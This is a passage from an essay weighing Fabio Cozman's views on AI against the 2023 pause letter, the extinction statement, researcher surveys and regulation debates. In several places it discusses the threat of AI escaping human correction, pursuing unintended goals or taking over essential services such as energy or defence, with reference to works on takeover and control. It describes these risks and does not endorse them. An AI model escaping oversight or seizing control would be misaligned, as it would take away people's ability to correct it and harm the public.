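That remark no longer holds up well. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* The mathematician Paul Erdős posed the conjecture in 1946. It concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid, spaced one unit apart, form 12 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that, as points are added, the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. To disprove this, the model had to find arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows and prove that they exceed the limit.

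One reading is that language models went further than Cozman expected. In 2024 he doubted that they were enough for sophisticated reasoning, and settling an 80-year-old problem is sophisticated reasoning by any ordinary standard. The solution was not in any textbook for the model to repeat. Cozman could reply that the language model must have developed an internal model of the mathematics, which he said a reasoning system would need. But that would defend only part of his position, because if training produced the internal model, the separate techniques for knowledge and logic were less necessary than he thought.

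The other reading is that the field is adopting the mixture Cozman proposed. In November 2026, Anthropic published cryptography results found by an internal version of its Claude model, with proofs checked in Lean, according to The Record's December report *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Lean is a formal language in which people or programs can write mathematical proofs, and a checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Such checking is strictly symbolic, and Costa and Cozman had predicted closer links between LLMs and mathematical programs.

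The second reading gives Cozman too much credit if it means that the reasoning came from the checker. Lean can reject a bad proof, but a person or a model still has to find a good one among an immense number of possibilities, and here the Claude model found the results. Cozman expected logic to help machines reason, but its clearest contribution in this case was a guarantee of correctness, which he had rightly said language models lack. The Erdős result also needed a check from outside the model, and nine mathematicians verified the proof.

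Formal checking is also much easier in mathematics than in most of the situations that worried Cozman. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem as written, but people still have to make sure that the theorem matches what they meant. To check the chatbot's claim that the new mayor made the town safer, somebody would first have to define "safer" and decide to compare the town with its neighbours.

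## The pause letter and the extinction warnings

Cozman mainly complained that nobody could guarantee language models' answers, whereas the best-known warnings of 2023 concerned future systems that people might be unable to control. In March of that year, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By 29 March more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Kahn, 2023). The signatories described a race to build ever more powerful systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. Many critics doubted that a pause could work. Even Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist who signed on the first day, had doubts about putting one into practice, according to Murray,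 writing for the University of California. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, thought the letter understated the danger, and he wanted to shut everything down (Nakagawa, 2023).

The extinction statement followed in May, when the Center for AI Safety, a US research non-profit, published a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They proposed no particular measure, so people who disagreed about a pause could still sign. The basic argument is that people might be unable to stop or correct a far more capable machine if it pursued a goal they had not intended. Curto News, a news site, reported fears that an algorithm could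 take over essential services such as energy or defence. It also found it ironic that business leaders were raising the alarm while attracting billions of dollars to build the technology. That is a reason to question their motives, but it has little bearing on the size of the risk. Other critics said that talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing.

### No known comment from Cozman

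On 30 March 2023, Romani (2023) quoted three Brazilian researchers in the newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo*, all sceptical that a pause would happen. Reinaldo Bianchi, of the FEI university centre, pointed to nuclear weapons, which countries had kept developing for fear of their rivals. Anderson Soares, of the Federal University of Goiás, doubted that China would stop. Fernando Osório, a USP professor in São Carlos, compared the letter to climate targets, which countries adopt without a guarantee of meeting them.

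The history is more mixed than Bianchi's example suggests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961, but they kept building weapons, and France began testing during that period.

Cozman was not among the three, and no later comment by him on the pause letter or the extinction statement has turned up. Radio and podcast archives may hold one, and the lists of signatories would show whether he signed. The lack of a comment doesn't show that he rejected either text. His Rádio USP interview of November 2023 came after both, but it was about a report by the Brazilian Academy of Sciences, and Jornal da USP published only a summary. The risk chapter of that report, *Recomendações para o avanço da inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023), covers privacy, manipulation, discrimination and environmental disasters, and uses the word "extinction" only for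 jobs. In the July 2024 interview with Calvi's magazine, Cozman said he saw little hostility to AI among Brazilians, despite obvious worries about its risks and social effects. The published interview has no question about extinction.

### Superintelligence and science fiction

Cozman returned to superintelligence after the warnings, in the June 2024 article with Anna Helena Reali Costa. Its last paragraph covers long-term bets, such as quantum computing and direct links between machines and brains. Costa and Cozman then mention "even more ambitious" predictions, including conscious artefacts and superintelligent machines that could cause catastrophes. They consider these "at the moment" closer to science fiction than to the science and technology of AI. This is the closest Cozman is known to have come to replying to the extinction warnings in print, although the article mentions neither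 text and Costa co-wrote it.

Cozman's 2018 essay had reached a similar conclusion, on the grounds that the AI of the time lacked the abilities a catastrophe would require. Costa and Cozman give no reasons for theirs, although ChatGPT had appeared since then and they expected researchers to work towards assistants that make complex decisions. They also tell readers to expect sudden changes in the medium term.

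These views are compatible. If the field moves unpredictably, a detailed forecast of superintelligence is mostly guesswork, and so is a forecast that it will remain fiction. Signers of the extinction statement only had to think the risk serious enough to deserve priority, without predicting a catastrophe.

Cozman also raised the subject in his talks, and his undated slides on the "winters and summers" of AI include "Superintelligence: the human being is a mosquito" in a list of dystopias. The slides probably date from around late 2023 or later, because one of them follows the chapter headings of the Academy's report almost word for word. On another slide, Cozman asks whether it will be possible to create an artificial intelligence and answers yes, adding in brackets "not 'human', not 'general', not 'ideal'". If "not general" is a forecast, it rules out the kind of machine that worried many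 of the signatories, but he may only have been describing the kind of AI that he and his colleagues work on.

The slides also list "loss of control", which is easy to misread. In the 2018 essay, Cozman used the phrase for a group of dangers such as lost privacy and unexplained decisions. People who warn of extinction usually mean that a machine has escaped human correction. If a bank refuses someone a loan because of a program that its own staff do not understand, the customer has lost control in Cozman's sense, even though the bank can still switch the program off.

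In the essay, Cozman imagines a world with "superintelligent and docile machines" and warns that privacy violations, failures and unexplained decisions could persist there. Many people who fear extinction would agree, but they think making such machines docile is the hard part. Cozman assumes docility in this example and doesn't discuss how to achieve it.

### What AI researchers expected

Costa and Cozman begin their article by citing *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. They describe it as a set of forecasts for the next 200 years that focuses on AI's effects on the economy and society. Their own article covers a shorter period and concentrates on research. They do not mention what the respondents thought about extinction.

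Grace and colleagues asked different groups differently worded questions. When they asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 5%. When they asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10% or more.

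The two medians are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The groups may have differed by chance, or mentioning a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Expertise in building AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects, and only about 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part. The survey is therefore a poor measure of the risk itself, but it shows that many published AI researchers took the possibility seriously. Costa and Cozman could have said so before comparing the possibility to science fiction.

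### Regulation and restraint

Cozman wrote more about how far governments should restrict AI. In 2018 he wanted laws against the misuse of data and discriminatory decisions, but warned that general bans based on "abstract fears" would only add bureaucracy and reduce productivity. One of his examples was a law meant to prevent unethical behaviour but so strict that nobody could test a device that communicates with people.

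In 2020, Cozman wrote that excessive control of AI could block large improvements in the quality of life. He argued that if Brazil held AI back for fear of setbacks, other countries would gain an advantage, and Brazil would have to buy and adapt their technology. He also accepted that some sectors would need regulation so that workers and machines could prosper together.

Costa and Cozman took a similar position in 2024. They expected countries with a "more cautious and considered" approach to do better, and countries that banned AI to face worse economic and social conditions than those that adopted it carefully. They admitted that it would be hard to encourage "good" AI while controlling "bad" AI, and that nobody could clearly predict which efforts would work. They expected lawmakers to focus on who is liable for AI's mistakes and how to measure its risks. They also expected companies to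 seek certification that their systems were socially acceptable, through self-regulation, certifying bodies or central agencies.

A month later, Cozman complained in Calvi's magazine that Brazil had many discussions about how to regulate AI but few about how to organise its development at home. In his slides, he calls for "measured and intelligent" regulation.

Cozman is therefore a critic of bans, but the pause letter proposed something narrower. The table shows how far his objections apply to that proposal.

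| Cozman's objection | Does it apply to the proposed pause? |
|---|---|
| General bans based on abstract fears do more harm than good (2018) | Partly: the feared systems did not exist yet, but the proposal had a specific threshold and could have ended after six months |
| A country that holds AI back must buy it from others (2020) | Only if some labs or countries carry on |
| Countries that ban AI will do worse (2024, with Costa) | Hardly: people could have gone on using ChatGPT and other existing systems |
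| Brazil discusses regulation more than local development (2024) | No: Brazil could have trained people and built smaller models during a pause |

The 2020 objection matters most, and it depends on who stops. Suppose the leading foreign labs improve their models by ten points in six months, on an invented scale, while Brazilian labs improve theirs by four. If both continue, the gap grows by six points. If Brazil alone stops, it grows by ten. If the leading labs stop and Brazilian labs continue with models below the GPT-4 threshold, it shrinks by four.

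A pause that everyone respected might therefore have reduced the dependence that Cozman feared. He and Costa expected AI to substantially widen disparities between nations, leaving many "at the mercy" of advances made elsewhere. But if American labs had paused and Chinese labs had not, Brazil might have bought its technology from China instead. Cozman is not known to have discussed either possibility.

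The Academia Brasileira de Ciências took a firmer line than Cozman is known to have taken in writing. It said new rules should protect society but should not "delay or paralyse" the development of AI, which, taken literally, would exclude even a short pause. Cozman presented the report's findings on the radio, and the published summary includes no objection from him, but there is no evidence that he helped write the report.

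### Present harms and extreme risks

Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who led the work on the pause letter, gave a useful reply to people who would rather deal with present harms. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he says he never expected an immediate pause. He mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether AI development should slow down, and he also wanted governments to have time to set safety standards. The Brazilian researchers' doubts about enforcement therefore only partly answer him.

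Tegmark expected "a lot of lesser disasters" before any extinction, much as Cozman had expected subtler dystopias to come first. He thought making companies liable for those disasters would help create a culture of safety and give people time to prepare for worse. If an AI leads a hospital to give patients bad advice, the hospital can compensate them and replace the system, but a lawsuit would come too late for an extinction, and no one would be left to learn from it. Tegmark therefore wanted companies to demonstrate safety in advance, as drug makers do. He compared the most dangerous AI research to work on deadly viruses, which needs close supervision even inside a laboratory.

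This argument is stronger if AI advances quickly. Douthat (2025) spoke to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, under a headline about "total A.I. domination" in 2027. A government that began with the lesser problems would then have about two years to solve them and prepare for the greater one.

Even a small chance of extinction can outweigh a large present harm in a simple calculation. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance that everyone dies means an expected loss of 80 million lives. If the chance is one in ten million, the expected loss is 800. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between the two probabilities. The calculation also omits whether a pause would reduce the risk, and by how much.

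Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a strong case for the other side in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI's effects to be large but gradual, because people and institutions take time to change how they work. They think this gives society time to control AI by fairly ordinary means. If they are right, discrimination, job losses, inequality and the concentration of power matter far more than machines escaping human control. They also distrust drastic policies that rest on guesses about catastrophe. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies, for example, could concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They prefer to make society more resilient, which would help in many possible futures.

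Their argument fits Cozman's priorities well, including his 2023 call for a society ready to analyse what chatbots produce. It is weakest, and Tegmark's is strongest, on the possibility that a system could do serious damage before most institutions had adopted it. In that case, the slow spread of AI through the economy would give little protection.

The two concerns may compete less than the dispute suggests. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading headlines about catastrophic risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured public opinion, not whether the warnings divert research money or lawmakers'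 time.

Cozman and his colleagues wanted methods to keep a language model's errors within a chosen limit. Such methods could help both a hospital worried about wrong doses and a lab worried about losing control of its systems. A pause is a harder choice than this kind of technical work because it also delays benefits, such as the better medical diagnoses Cozman hoped for in 2020.
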